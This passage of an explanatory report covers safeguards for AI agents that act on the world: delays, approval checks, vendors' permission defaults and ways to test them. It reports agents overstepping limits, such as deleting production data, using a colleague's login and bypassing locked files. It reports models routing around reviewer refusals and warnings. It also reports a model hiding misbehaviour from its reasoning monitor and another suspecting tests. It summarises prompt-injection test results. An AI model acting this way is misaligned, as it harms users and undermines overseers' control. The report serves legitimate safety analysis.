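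It is unclear how much fraud the UK delays have stopped. The consultancy Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams over the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023, but its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) evaluates a different rule, which made banks reimburse victims and began three weeks before the delay power. The banks' own count shows losses rising, by 19% to £576.4 million in 2025 (Seers, Reuters) and by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026 (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026). UK Finance, the banks' trade association, explains that Frontier counts a scam when it happens, while the banks count it when they close the claim. Neither series shows how many payments the banks delayed.

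The gap between those dates shows why a bank can't just wait for the victim to object. Frontier Economics notes that victims of investment scams may take a long time to realise what has happened, so most such payments would go through if the bank released them after four days without an objection. The bank has to look for the fraud itself and then convince the payer of it, because the payer might otherwise send the money through another bank.

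A time lock suits changes that affect many people. For example, someone queues a change to a blockchain contract, a program that holds and moves money under fixed rules. Everyone can see the change during the delay, and users who dislike it can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

A time lock also delays repairs. In September 2021, token holders at the lending service Compound approved an update with a bug that gave some users far too many reward tokens. Nobody stopped the update during the public review, the vote or the delay. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payouts and that any fix would need the same seven-day process. Tokens worth tens of millions of dollars went out in the meantime. A hold on an action should therefore never delay the command that stops it.

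Holds on outward actions are less common in agent software. Claude Code, Codex and Cordon all let an action take effect as soon as it passes their checks. The shop can build a hold from ordinary software features. Outlook, for example, has a rule that delays outgoing messages by up to two hours.

### How many wrong emails a hold would stop

A hold only stops the mistakes that someone notices in time:

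errors stopped = errors made × share that someone who can cancel notices before release

Suppose the shop agent sends one email per case, or 400 a day, and 4 of them are wrong. To estimate what share of errors it notices, the shop reviews its last 100 wrong emails, all sent without a hold, and records how and when it found out about each one.

| How the shop found out | Within 5 minutes | 5 to 60 minutes | Later |
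|---|---|---|---|
| A later step in the case contradicted the email | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| An employee saw it in the log | 2 | 18 | 15 |
| The customer replied | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| A monthly check found it | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The shop noticed 15 of these mistakes within five minutes and 57 within an hour. A hold can be expected to stop fewer, because customers can't reply to an email they haven't received. Without their replies, the shop would have noticed 10 within five minutes and 32 within an hour.

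| | No hold | 5-minute hold | 60-minute hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong emails stopped per day | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Wrong emails delivered per day | 4 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Total delay to correct emails per day | 0 | 33 hours | 396 hours |

The longer hold stops about 0.9 more wrong emails a day but adds 363 hours to customers' combined wait. An extra hour hardly matters to a customer waiting for a refund confirmation, so the longer hold is probably worth it for those emails. An hour may be too long for a customer who wants to correct her delivery address before the parcel leaves. The shop should therefore set the hold by type of email.

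The 32% also depends on employees being at work. They account for 20 of the 32 catches, so an hour's hold at 3 a.m. would stop only about 12% of wrong emails. The shop could count only staffed hours toward the hold, so that emails written overnight would go out in the morning.

Banks avoid most of the delay by holding only suspicious payments. UK Finance's *Roundtable UKF paper on risk based approach to sending payments* gives the share of payments that trigger a fraud alert as 0.04% to 0.2%. At that rate the shop would flag less than one email a day, too few to catch the four that are wrong. If a looser filter flagged 40 emails a day, including two of the four wrong ones, and staff read them all within the hour and recognised 60% of the mistakes, they would stop 1.2 a day. That is nearly as many as with an hour's hold on everything, and it delays a tenth as many emails, though someone has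 to read 40 a day.

Just before the hold ends, the shop's program can also check on its own, without staff, whether the customer has written again or the order has changed. If so, it returns the draft to the agent.

### Recall after delivery

A sender can't take back an email once the recipient's mail server has accepted it. Outlook's recall feature works only within one organisation, where the same system runs both mailboxes. The shop can only send a second email asking the customer to ignore the first, which may only draw attention to a leaked address.

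Payments are easier to recall in principle, but the sender depends on the recipient or a court to get the money back. On August 11, 2020, Citibank, which handled a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but also sent them the full principal of nearly $900 million. According to the law firm Choate (2022), some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but others, who had received more than $500 million, refused.

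A trial judge sided with the lenders who refused to return the money, and an appeals court overturned his ruling on September 8, 2022, more than two years after the payment. Judge Park (2022) explains in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* that US law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake, but the law can protect a creditor who was owed the money. The appeals court decided that this exception did not apply, partly because Revlon's principal was not due until 2023.

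Citibank's staff found the error in the bank's own records the next morning, so an overnight hold might have stopped the payment, provided those records had shown it while it was still pending. The trial judge found that the lenders had believed the money was a genuine repayment. Faegre Drinker's *Banks Urged to Create Payment Notice Standards After $900M Transfer Error* (2021) describes the judge's suggestion that banks always send a notice a set time before each payment, so that a recipient could recognise a payment without one as a mistake. The shop could likewise tell customers the exact amount of a large refund a day ahead.

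### Why three approvers missed the Citibank error

Three people handled the Citibank payment before it left the bank. Banks call this control maker-checker. A maker enters the payment, and a checker compares it with the instructions before the system releases it. For large amounts, Citibank added a senior approver.

According to the trial judge, Jesse Furman, the bank's loan software would have kept the principal inside the bank only if the maker had changed three settings, but he changed one. The checker and the approver looked at the transaction and also believed that one was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't state how much. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning looked normal.

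The two-person rule for nuclear weapons guards against a different danger, one person acting alone. In missile launch centres, the keys were too far apart for one person to turn both. The US version of the rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. None of the three people who took part at Citibank could recognise the wrong step.

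### The check that Knight Capital did not have

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened at a brokerage with no second check. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

1. Knight wrote new code for the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. The code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 and meant to delete.
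2. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the program's eight servers. Nobody reviewed the work.
3. On August 1, customers' orders turned on the switch, and the eighth server ran the old function. It kept sending orders that it had already filled, because Knight had moved the part that counted the shares in 2005 and never retested the function.
4. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

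The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have found the missed server. This check would have been stronger than Citibank's because the second technician would have compared the eight servers directly, without relying on what the first technician believed he had done. A program could make the same comparison and block the new code from starting unless all eight matched.

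Knight also had time to act, because its system sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In the formula's terms, the evidence arrived before release but nobody noticed it. Unlike the spending caps in the shop's policy engine, the $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated was not connected to anything that could stop orders.

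Staff made things worse when they tried to repair the system by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, because those servers then began running the old function too. The SEC said Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One employee should be able to stop the shop agent without asking anyone, and a second should confirm any repair before the agent restarts.

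### Outside approval in software teams

Software teams check changes mainly through peer review, in which a colleague who knows the code reads the change, or external approval, in which a manager or board outside the team has to agree before release. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim compared the two in *Accelerate* (2018), using surveys of software professionals. Teams with external approval released changes more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure, but their changes were no less likely to fail. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better overall. In 2019 the same research programme again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

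The surveys rely on people's reports about their own teams, and they can't show that approval has no effect. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up approval boards, and their higher underlying risk could hide a benefit. The failure rate also counts a brief outage and a loss as large as Knight's the same way, so a board that prevented one disaster in ten years would hardly change it.

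Some companies' regulators or auditors also require someone other than the author to approve each change. Forsgren and her coauthors argue that peer review can provide this separation when automatic tests then check every change and reject the bad ones. Their argument fits the Knight case, where the missing check, a comparison of servers, didn't need a board. A board that reads a description of a change learns only what the author believes about it.

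### What makes a second check independent

Adding a reviewer helps most when reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If each one misses 20% of wrong payments and their misses are unrelated, two reviewers will both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and three will all miss 0.8%.

Now suppose that 15% of wrong payments look right to everyone because the screen is misleading, and that each reviewer misses about 6% of the others. Each reviewer still misses about 20% in total, but two together miss 15.3% and three miss 15.0%, so the third adds almost nothing. Adding reviewers would not have fixed Citibank's process if they all misunderstood the settings in the same way.

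Two reviewers are less likely to make the same mistake if they have different information, different incentives and enough time. Someone who only reads the first person's explanation inherits its errors. Someone whose job is to get a payment out has a reason not to look too closely, especially if a colleague has already approved it. A later check can use facts that did not exist at the time of the first.

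If the customer did order both a lamp and a chair, four possible second checks on the agent's $180 refund differ a lot on these points.

| Second check | Information | Incentive | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, reading the same conversation | Same | Same, to finish the case | Seconds |
| Another model, with order data fetched by the shop's program | Partly different | Different, if its only task is to judge the refund | Seconds |
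| An employee who reads the agent's recommendation | Mostly the same | To clear the queue | As long as the queue allows |
| An employee who looks at the orders first and then sees the recommendation | Different | Different, if she answers for refund losses | Longer |

A second copy of the same model is a weak second approver. Both copies were trained on the same data, so they probably misread the same requests, and both see any text planted in the conversation. A different model with its own source of facts is better, though it can still have some of the same tendencies as the first. Its incentives are also harder to judge than a person's, because it has no job to lose.

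A person and a model differ more than two models do, but pairing them helps less than it appears to when the person pays little attention. In Anthropic's study, paid testers stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer also stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers had been added to the reviewer, the share of dangerous commands stopped would therefore have risen by less than one percentage point.

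The fourth check in the table is probably the best for large refunds. The employee sees the two orders on the shop's screen and answers whether either is a duplicate before she sees what the agent proposed. If her answer differs from the agent's, the refund waits. Checking ten such refunds a day takes 50 minutes, at five minutes each.

A customer may be the person best placed to object to an account closure. When the agent closes the son's account as a duplicate, the shop can email the address on that account a notice with a link to restore it within the 30 days. The son knows that his account and his father's belong to different people, and he wants his back. This doesn't work for refunds, because a customer who receives $50 she isn't owed has little reason to report it.

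## How commercial agent products differ

When a business buys an agent instead of building one, the vendor chooses the safeguards, including which actions the agent can take without asking, who judges the rest and what an administrator can forbid. These choices differ widely between vendors, and several changed between August and November 2026.

### Coding agents

Zhong and colleagues compared the safeguards of six coding agents. When the agents used their built-in file tools, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode edited files in the project folder without asking. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code asked before each write. Outside the project, Gemini CLI and Copilot refused access, while Cursor allowed it. Codex and Cursor ran shell commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot did so only if the user turned the sandbox on, and OpenCode had no sandbox.

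Claude Code has since moved to the other end of this comparison, because its interactive sessions now start in auto mode. According to Anthropic, auto mode's reviewer blocks several kinds of action by default, including production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, `terraform destroy`, and the deletion of stored data that the agent did not create and the user did not name. The last two cover the mistakes that deleted Grigorev's and PocketOS's databases.

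To lift many of these blocks, the user has to name the action and its target. Grigorev's agreement to `terraform destroy` should therefore not have been enough, since he didn't know that the command covered production. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command himself. A project's settings file can't turn on auto mode or the mode that skips checks, which keeps a downloaded project from loosening the rules on the user's machine.

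Codex relies more on its sandbox, which restricts writing and network access much more than reading. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and build tools need files from all over the machine, so OpenAI accepts that the agent may be able to read passwords stored outside the workspace. It also describes an attack that the sandbox would miss, in which the agent alters the project's installed copy of Prettier, a code formatter. Git often ignores the folder that holds it, so the change might not show up in a review, and the user's editor could run the altered copy outside the sandbox the next time the user saved a file.

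According to OpenAI's documentation from May, Codex recommends workspace access when a folder is under version control and read-only access when it isn't, so the agent has more freedom when the user can undo its edits. Codex also asks for approval whenever a tool is marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked as read-only. If the user has turned on Auto-review, the reviewer refuses actions it rates as a critical risk, and an action doesn't run if its review fails or times out.

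Some of that documentation is out of date. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI removed `--full-auto`, a shortcut that many scripts used to run Codex without prompts, and retired the "untrusted" approval setting. The sandbox on Linux and Windows also now fails closed, so it blocks forbidden paths where it might earlier have let a command through. Scripts can still get workspace access, but their writers now have to request it explicitly.

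Thomas's *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* ("GitHub Copilot extends assisted permissions across its development tools") describes a mode that became generally available on October 26. A model assesses each request to run a command, open a file path or visit a web address. It approves those it rates as clearly safe and, unlike Claude Code's auto mode, leaves all the others for the user to decide. This helps only if the user reads the prompt, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

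A separate Copilot feature can replace a human check. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot approve proposed code changes. The setting is off by default. Claude Code's reviewer, by contrast, blocks the agent from merging a change that no person has approved, unless the user authorises it.

### Purchases, messages and logins

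ChatGPT Work is an OpenAI agent, launched in July 2026, that works across apps and files for hours at a time. News Anyway's *ChatGPT Work Tips for Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reports, based on a site that collects OpenAI's release notes, that since August 25 the agent's browser can act on websites where the user is signed in. It supports password managers and asks for confirmation before "consequential actions", a vague phrase that leaves much to the judgement of the person or system classifying the action. On a signed-in site, the agent can also do most of what the user could do, a broad permission similar to the PocketOS token, which allowed more than its creator intended.

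ChatGPT's "dots" are personal assistants that keep working between conversations. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* explains that a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet needs the user's approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. The agent can't supply a fingerprint, so this check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A dot can also make approved purchases with a card the user has saved on a merchant's website, and the biometric check may not apply to those purchases.

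For email, Tom's Guide suggests telling the dot to draft messages but send them only after the user approves the exact wording and recipients. It also suggests stating that a budget is a limit and does not authorise a purchase. Both rules are sensible, but nothing outside the model enforces them, so not connecting the mailbox is safer.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a stricter optional setting that turns off ChatGPT's Agent Mode and limits browsing to stored copies of pages. On personal accounts it also blocks connected apps from making changes, which disables shopping. A planted instruction can still reach the model, but there are fewer ways to send data out. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's network access.

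When Claude Code controls the browser in auto mode through Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension, the agent may open sites that the user named, but the reviewer blocks actions that could send page content or login details to another site. The reviewer judges messages by their content and blocks sensitive details that the user has not authorised for that recipient, so a harmless but unwanted message could go out.

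Some companies have closed that gap themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve any email or Slack message. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when the agent comments on colleagues' code, and engineers at his company block all recursive deletion. These customer stories from Anthropic's own blog show what careful users add to the defaults, but not how many do so.

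### An enterprise platform

GitLab's Duo Agent Platform runs agents on the machines that handle a company's automated jobs, where often nobody is present to answer a prompt. GitLab says the owners of a group of projects, or the administrators of the whole installation, set a list of websites the agents can reach, and individual projects can extend it. Agents can write only to their working directory and a temporary folder, and they can't read the folder that holds SSH login keys.

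However, if the job can't create the sandbox, for example because it lacks the necessary privileges, the agent runs without one by default. The only sign is a warning in the job's log. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make such jobs fail instead, and projects can't override this. The setting doesn't fully guarantee a sandbox, because a project that supplies its own software image also supplies the program that creates the sandbox.

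### The products side by side

The table gives default behaviour unless it names a mode.

| Product | Runs without asking | Who decides the rest | What the user can restore | What an administrator can lock | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reads, and edits in the project folder | A reviewer model, then the user after repeated blocks | Files changed by its editing tools, for about 30 days | Auto mode off, and actions to deny | Anthropic, Nov 24, 2026 |
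| Codex | Work inside the sandbox, with no network | The user, or Auto-review if she selects it | Whatever she has committed to Git | Sandbox modes, websites and choice of reviewer | OpenAI, Nov 22, 2026; approvals and locks, May 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | In assisted mode, actions a model rates as clearly safe | The user | Files and chat, from VS Code checkpoints | The starting mode, and bans on assisted mode or "Allow All" | Thomas, Oct 26, 2026 |
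| Cursor | File edits, even outside the project | The user, if a command fails in the sandbox | The agent's own edits, from checkpoints | Not compared | Zhong and colleagues, Sep 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Reads in the project folder | The user | Files, if she turned on checkpoints | Not compared | Zhong and colleagues, Sep 2026 |
| GitLab Duo | Work inside the sandbox, with listed websites | Nobody, since the sandbox blocks it | Whatever is in the project's Git history | Websites, and no runs without a sandbox | GitLab, Dec 1, 2026 |
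| ChatGPT Work browser | Routine steps on signed-in websites | The user, for consequential actions | What the website lets her cancel | Apps and actions for each role | News Anyway, Sep 30, 2026; locks, June 2026 |
| ChatGPT dot | Work in apps the user has connected | The user, for purchases | What the merchant will take back | Nothing on a personal account | Tom's Guide, Dec 4, 2026 |

Coding agents can restore files after a mistake, while the consumer products depend on the other party to reverse an action. Unlike the shop's refund limits, the limits in Claude Code and Codex count the reviewer's refusals, so an agent could make fifty wrong deletions without reaching the limit if the reviewer approved each one. Claude Code users can't change these limits. If the agent reaches one when no person is present, Claude Code denies the blocked action and the agent continues.

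### One test of two products

Vendors' descriptions don't show how well the defaults work, and direct comparisons are rare. In one, a July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 0 of 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. An attempt counted as successful if it led to an action such as leaking data, committing fraud or collecting passwords.

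In some ways the test was fair to Codex. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and gave both products the same browser tools. It had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which would more likely hurt newer Claude models than a rival's. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at least one step below their highest.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) calls the evaluation independent, but Anthropic commissioned it. The test left out each company's browser safeguards, so Anthropic describes the results as measuring the underlying model. OpenAI has since changed its reviewer, so the 5.83% figure may no longer hold.

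The lack of successes in 720 attempts also doesn't rule out risk. The attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and runs of the same scenario are much alike, so the sample is closer to 72 tests than 720. If 4% of all such attacks worked, a sample of 72 would still include no successful attacks about one time in twenty. The test also covers only attacks, while the PocketOS deletion and Grigorev's loss involved no attacker.

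### Why the defaults differ

Products differ partly because their agents run in different places. A local coding agent works among the user's own files and programs, so its maker has to restrict it without breaking the tools it needs. When OpenAI hosts Codex, the agent runs in a separate container with no access to the user's machine. The container can use the network and stored passwords during setup, but OpenAI removes the passwords, and by default the network access, before the agent starts. Hosting protects the user's files, but not an email account or shop the user connects to the agent.

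Users also differ in what they can judge. A developer can read a list of changed files and usually has Git to restore them, so coding products can let edits through and restrict actions that reach outside the project folder or use the network. Someone buying a coffee maker may not understand a tool call but can judge a price and a merchant's name, so it makes sense for consumer products to ask about the purchase itself.

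The person who approves an action may not be the one harmed by a mistake. A developer working on a personal project mostly risks her own work, and both Claude Code and Codex let her turn off nearly all the checks. In a company, the employer bears the loss, and administrators can stop employees from turning the checks off. OpenAI (2026) requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox that is read-only or limited to the workspace, and blocks pastebin.com, a site for posting text publicly. Its staff therefore can't use the third built-in profile listed in OpenAI's *Permissions*, which has no sandbox limits. Claude Code makes an exception for organisations that have applied its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and starts their sessions in manual mode. A mistake in those organisations could expose the data of patients who never agreed to use an agent.

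No vendor cites all these reasons, and vendors also have a commercial one. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the old default, which makes the product more useful and probably increases usage. The vendor gains from longer runs, while the user or her employer normally suffers the loss from a wrong deletion. The shop's customers are in a weaker position than either, because they can lose an account or have their address leaked but cannot change the agent's settings.

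## Testing whether the safeguards reduce harm

The shop now has limits, gates, holds and backups. It can track six measures to find out whether they reduce its losses.

| Measure | How the shop calculates it |
|---|---|
| Unrecovered loss per 1,000 cases | What is still missing after every attempt at recovery, divided by the number of cases, times 1,000 |
| Time to recover | From the wrong action to the restored state, including the time before anyone noticed |
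| Harmful actions stopped | The share of known wrong actions that a safeguard stopped |
| Harmless actions blocked | The share of correct actions that a safeguard stopped |
| Prompts per session | Approval prompts divided by cases |
| Safeguards switched off | The share of cases that ran with a gate disabled or loosened by an exception |

Unrecovered loss is the most important measure. If the shop recovers none of its wrong refunds, it loses $200 a day, or $500 per 1,000 cases. The other measures help explain why that figure changes. For example, a reviewer that stops 80% of the wrong actions it checks, but runs in only three-quarters of cases, stops 60% of all wrong actions.

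### Blocked actions and prevented harm

The number of blocked actions is easy to measure, but it overstates the harm prevented because many of those actions would have been harmless. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents ran without approval prompts and could reach production databases. Two of the agents issued commands to delete production tables. In both cases the developer had recently created the table as scratch space and meant to rebuild it, so no data was lost. A gate that blocked both commands would have recorded two prevented deletions of production tables without preventing any loss. The commands did reveal a weakness, since nothing in the setup distinguished a scratch table from a critical one.

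Agents also sometimes carry out a blocked action by another route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that begins just after Codex's automatic reviewer has refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the work environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that these were mostly low-stakes situations.

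Suppose the shop's gate blocks 60 refunds of $50 in a month. Staff find that 12 of them were wrong, and that in 3 of those cases the agent gave the customer store credit instead. The gate therefore prevented 9 × $50 = $450 of loss. Counting every blocked refund as a prevented loss would give $3,000. The gate also delayed 48 correct refunds.

### Four ways to test a safeguard

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
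|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded runs | Where a safeguard would have stepped in, or how another model would have continued | What people would have done next |
| Benchmark with planted hazards | How often an agent takes a known bait, or a gate stops it | How often such hazards arise in real work |
| Controlled study with people | Whether people notice a planted mistake | How they behave when their own work is at risk |
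| Comparison of real use | How much harm occurs with and without the safeguard | The safeguard's effect, if the groups differ in other ways |

Replay takes little effort because the runs already exist. But a simple replay like Waghmare and Sufi's can't show how a run would have continued after a pause. Anthropic's study with paid testers measured people's actual decisions, but on commands that couldn't hurt them.

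### Replaying real sessions with a new model

OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own employees, kept each conversation unchanged up to its last step, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each write a new ending. Another model simulated the tool outputs. A monitor rated the behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

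Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. If the models were equally prone to the flagged behaviour, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. In a similar comparison on 50,319 tasks, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66, a gap that would occur by chance about once in 40 times.

The main doubt is whether some of the drop is misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor judged the models largely by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but excluding tasks where either model did so left the drop in misbehaviour about the same, at 57%. This comparison measured the effect of changing the model, but the shop could use the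 same method to compare two versions of a gate.

Anthropic uses a harsher version, according to *Claude Code*, a page of outside notes on the company's documentation. It cuts real internal sessions just before a model did something destructive, then has Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview continue from there. Using only sessions in which Opus 4.6 had failed would bias the comparison in Mythos Preview's favor. Anthropic also used sessions in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, and Mythos Preview was still less destructive than Opus 4.6.

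### Planted hazards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card also includes a test of destructive actions in a simulated production system. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same outside notes, gives the failure rates as 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. According to the notes, Mythos Preview still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. In a later card, Anthropic describes reckless and destructive actions as "substantially reduced" in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7.

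OpenAI's September card includes a set of test tasks in email, sales and other workplace programs, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction telling the model when to get the user's approval.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
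|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by four-fifths. It helped Astra much less, because Astra made few of these mistakes without it. The zeros for destructive action are encouraging, but a model that passes 300 out of 300 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. Unauthorized transactions are the bigger worry for the shop, because even Astra with the policy made them in 4.3% of the relevant tests.

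For *Overeager Coding Agents*, independent researchers Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 harmless requests that tempt an agent to overreach. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of the production passwords, which is in a file named like an old backup. Three of the four products tested deleted that file. The researchers ran the products with their permission gates off and counted the runs in which the agent took at least one forbidden action.

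| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model overreached 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, though its figures exclude runs that timed out. A person who rechecked 50 runs agreed with about three-quarters of the overreach flags and found no missed overreach. The false flags all came from one kind of scenario, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

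A test can also understate overreach if its prompts state which actions the user has authorised. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code overreached in 3.9% of 76 scenarios when the prompt included this information and in 15.8% when the prompt left it out. The effect was much smaller on the full benchmark, where Qu and colleagues varied other features at the same time. The shop should still test its agent on requests as vague as those its customers write.

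*SNARE* (2026) covers the same kinds of overreach with 1,000 scenarios and 10,000 runs. In one example, all four combinations of product and model leaked production passwords during an ordinary data migration. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) has 365 tasks in which someone falsely tells an agent that its work contains a mistake. Some agents then damage the work while trying to fix it, more often when they have just finished it. A shop customer could trigger this by falsely insisting that the agent had closed the wrong account.

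An agent may also behave better if it recognises a test. To make tests more realistic, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start from real coding sessions and have a model play the user from a chosen point on. A judge took these continuations for real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch. The first two figures are based on only ten sessions.

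In one of their setups, much like the start of the PocketOS incident, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file. The three models they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of sessions. In another setup, the agent needs to edit a file that is locked against changes. After the researchers updated the project's instructions to explicitly ban bypassing the lock, two models stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did. A written rule may therefore work for one model and fail for another, which is a reason to repeat the tests whenever the shop changes models.

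### Anthropic's comparison of real use

The most direct evidence that an automatic reviewer reduces harm comes from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

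Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested, which makes it less likely that the company chose level 7 because it favored auto mode.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, then out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual ones and 72 auto-mode ones would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be worse. The same is true whenever the system flags auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4). This is conceivable, because agents run longer without interruption in auto mode and so have more chances to trigger a flag, but Anthropic doesn't publish the flag rates that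 would settle it. Longer sessions also complete more work, so a comparison per task might favour auto mode even if it did worse per session.

Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic recommended manual review for high-stakes production changes. Suppose 10% of flagged sessions involving production contain serious harm and 1% of the others do, whatever the mode. If 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto-mode sessions involved production, the serious harm rates would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the mode made no difference. Self-selection could also make auto mode look worse than it is, if the people who chose it gave their agents the most freedom.

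The grading is a smaller concern. A grader built on a similar model could share the reviewer's tendency to treat actions as user-approved, and would then miss the same harm the reviewer let through. But this would explain the whole gap only if the grader were just 38% as likely to detect harm in auto-mode sessions as in manual ones.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many sessions it graded. With 100 in each group, a gap this size could easily be due to chance, but with 500 that would be very unlikely. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and accounts that share their data may differ from companies with confidential code.

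The comparison makes it somewhat more likely that auto mode does less harm than typical manual approval, but it can't show how much less. It also doesn't measure unrecovered loss, since a deleted database counts as harm even if a backup restores it. A stronger test would randomly assign new users to one of the two modes and report harm per 1,000 sessions across all types of sessions.

### How many tasks a trial needs

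Even a randomised trial struggles with rare harm. The number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the harm rate without the safeguard and p₂ the rate with it. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. To detect a halving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000:

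n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.00049975) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

The trial therefore needs about 94,000 tasks, which would take the shop 235 days at 400 cases a day. OpenAI was able to detect a halving because it replayed more than 50,000 tasks with each model.

The shop's assumed error rate of 1% is easier to study. To detect a halving of that rate, the shop needs about 4,700 cases in each group, or 23 days of work. Someone also has to check all 9,400 cases for mistakes, which would take about 780 hours at five minutes each. A loss like the one at PocketOS, which might happen once in several years, is too rare to study in any trial the shop could run.

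### Restore drills and planted errors

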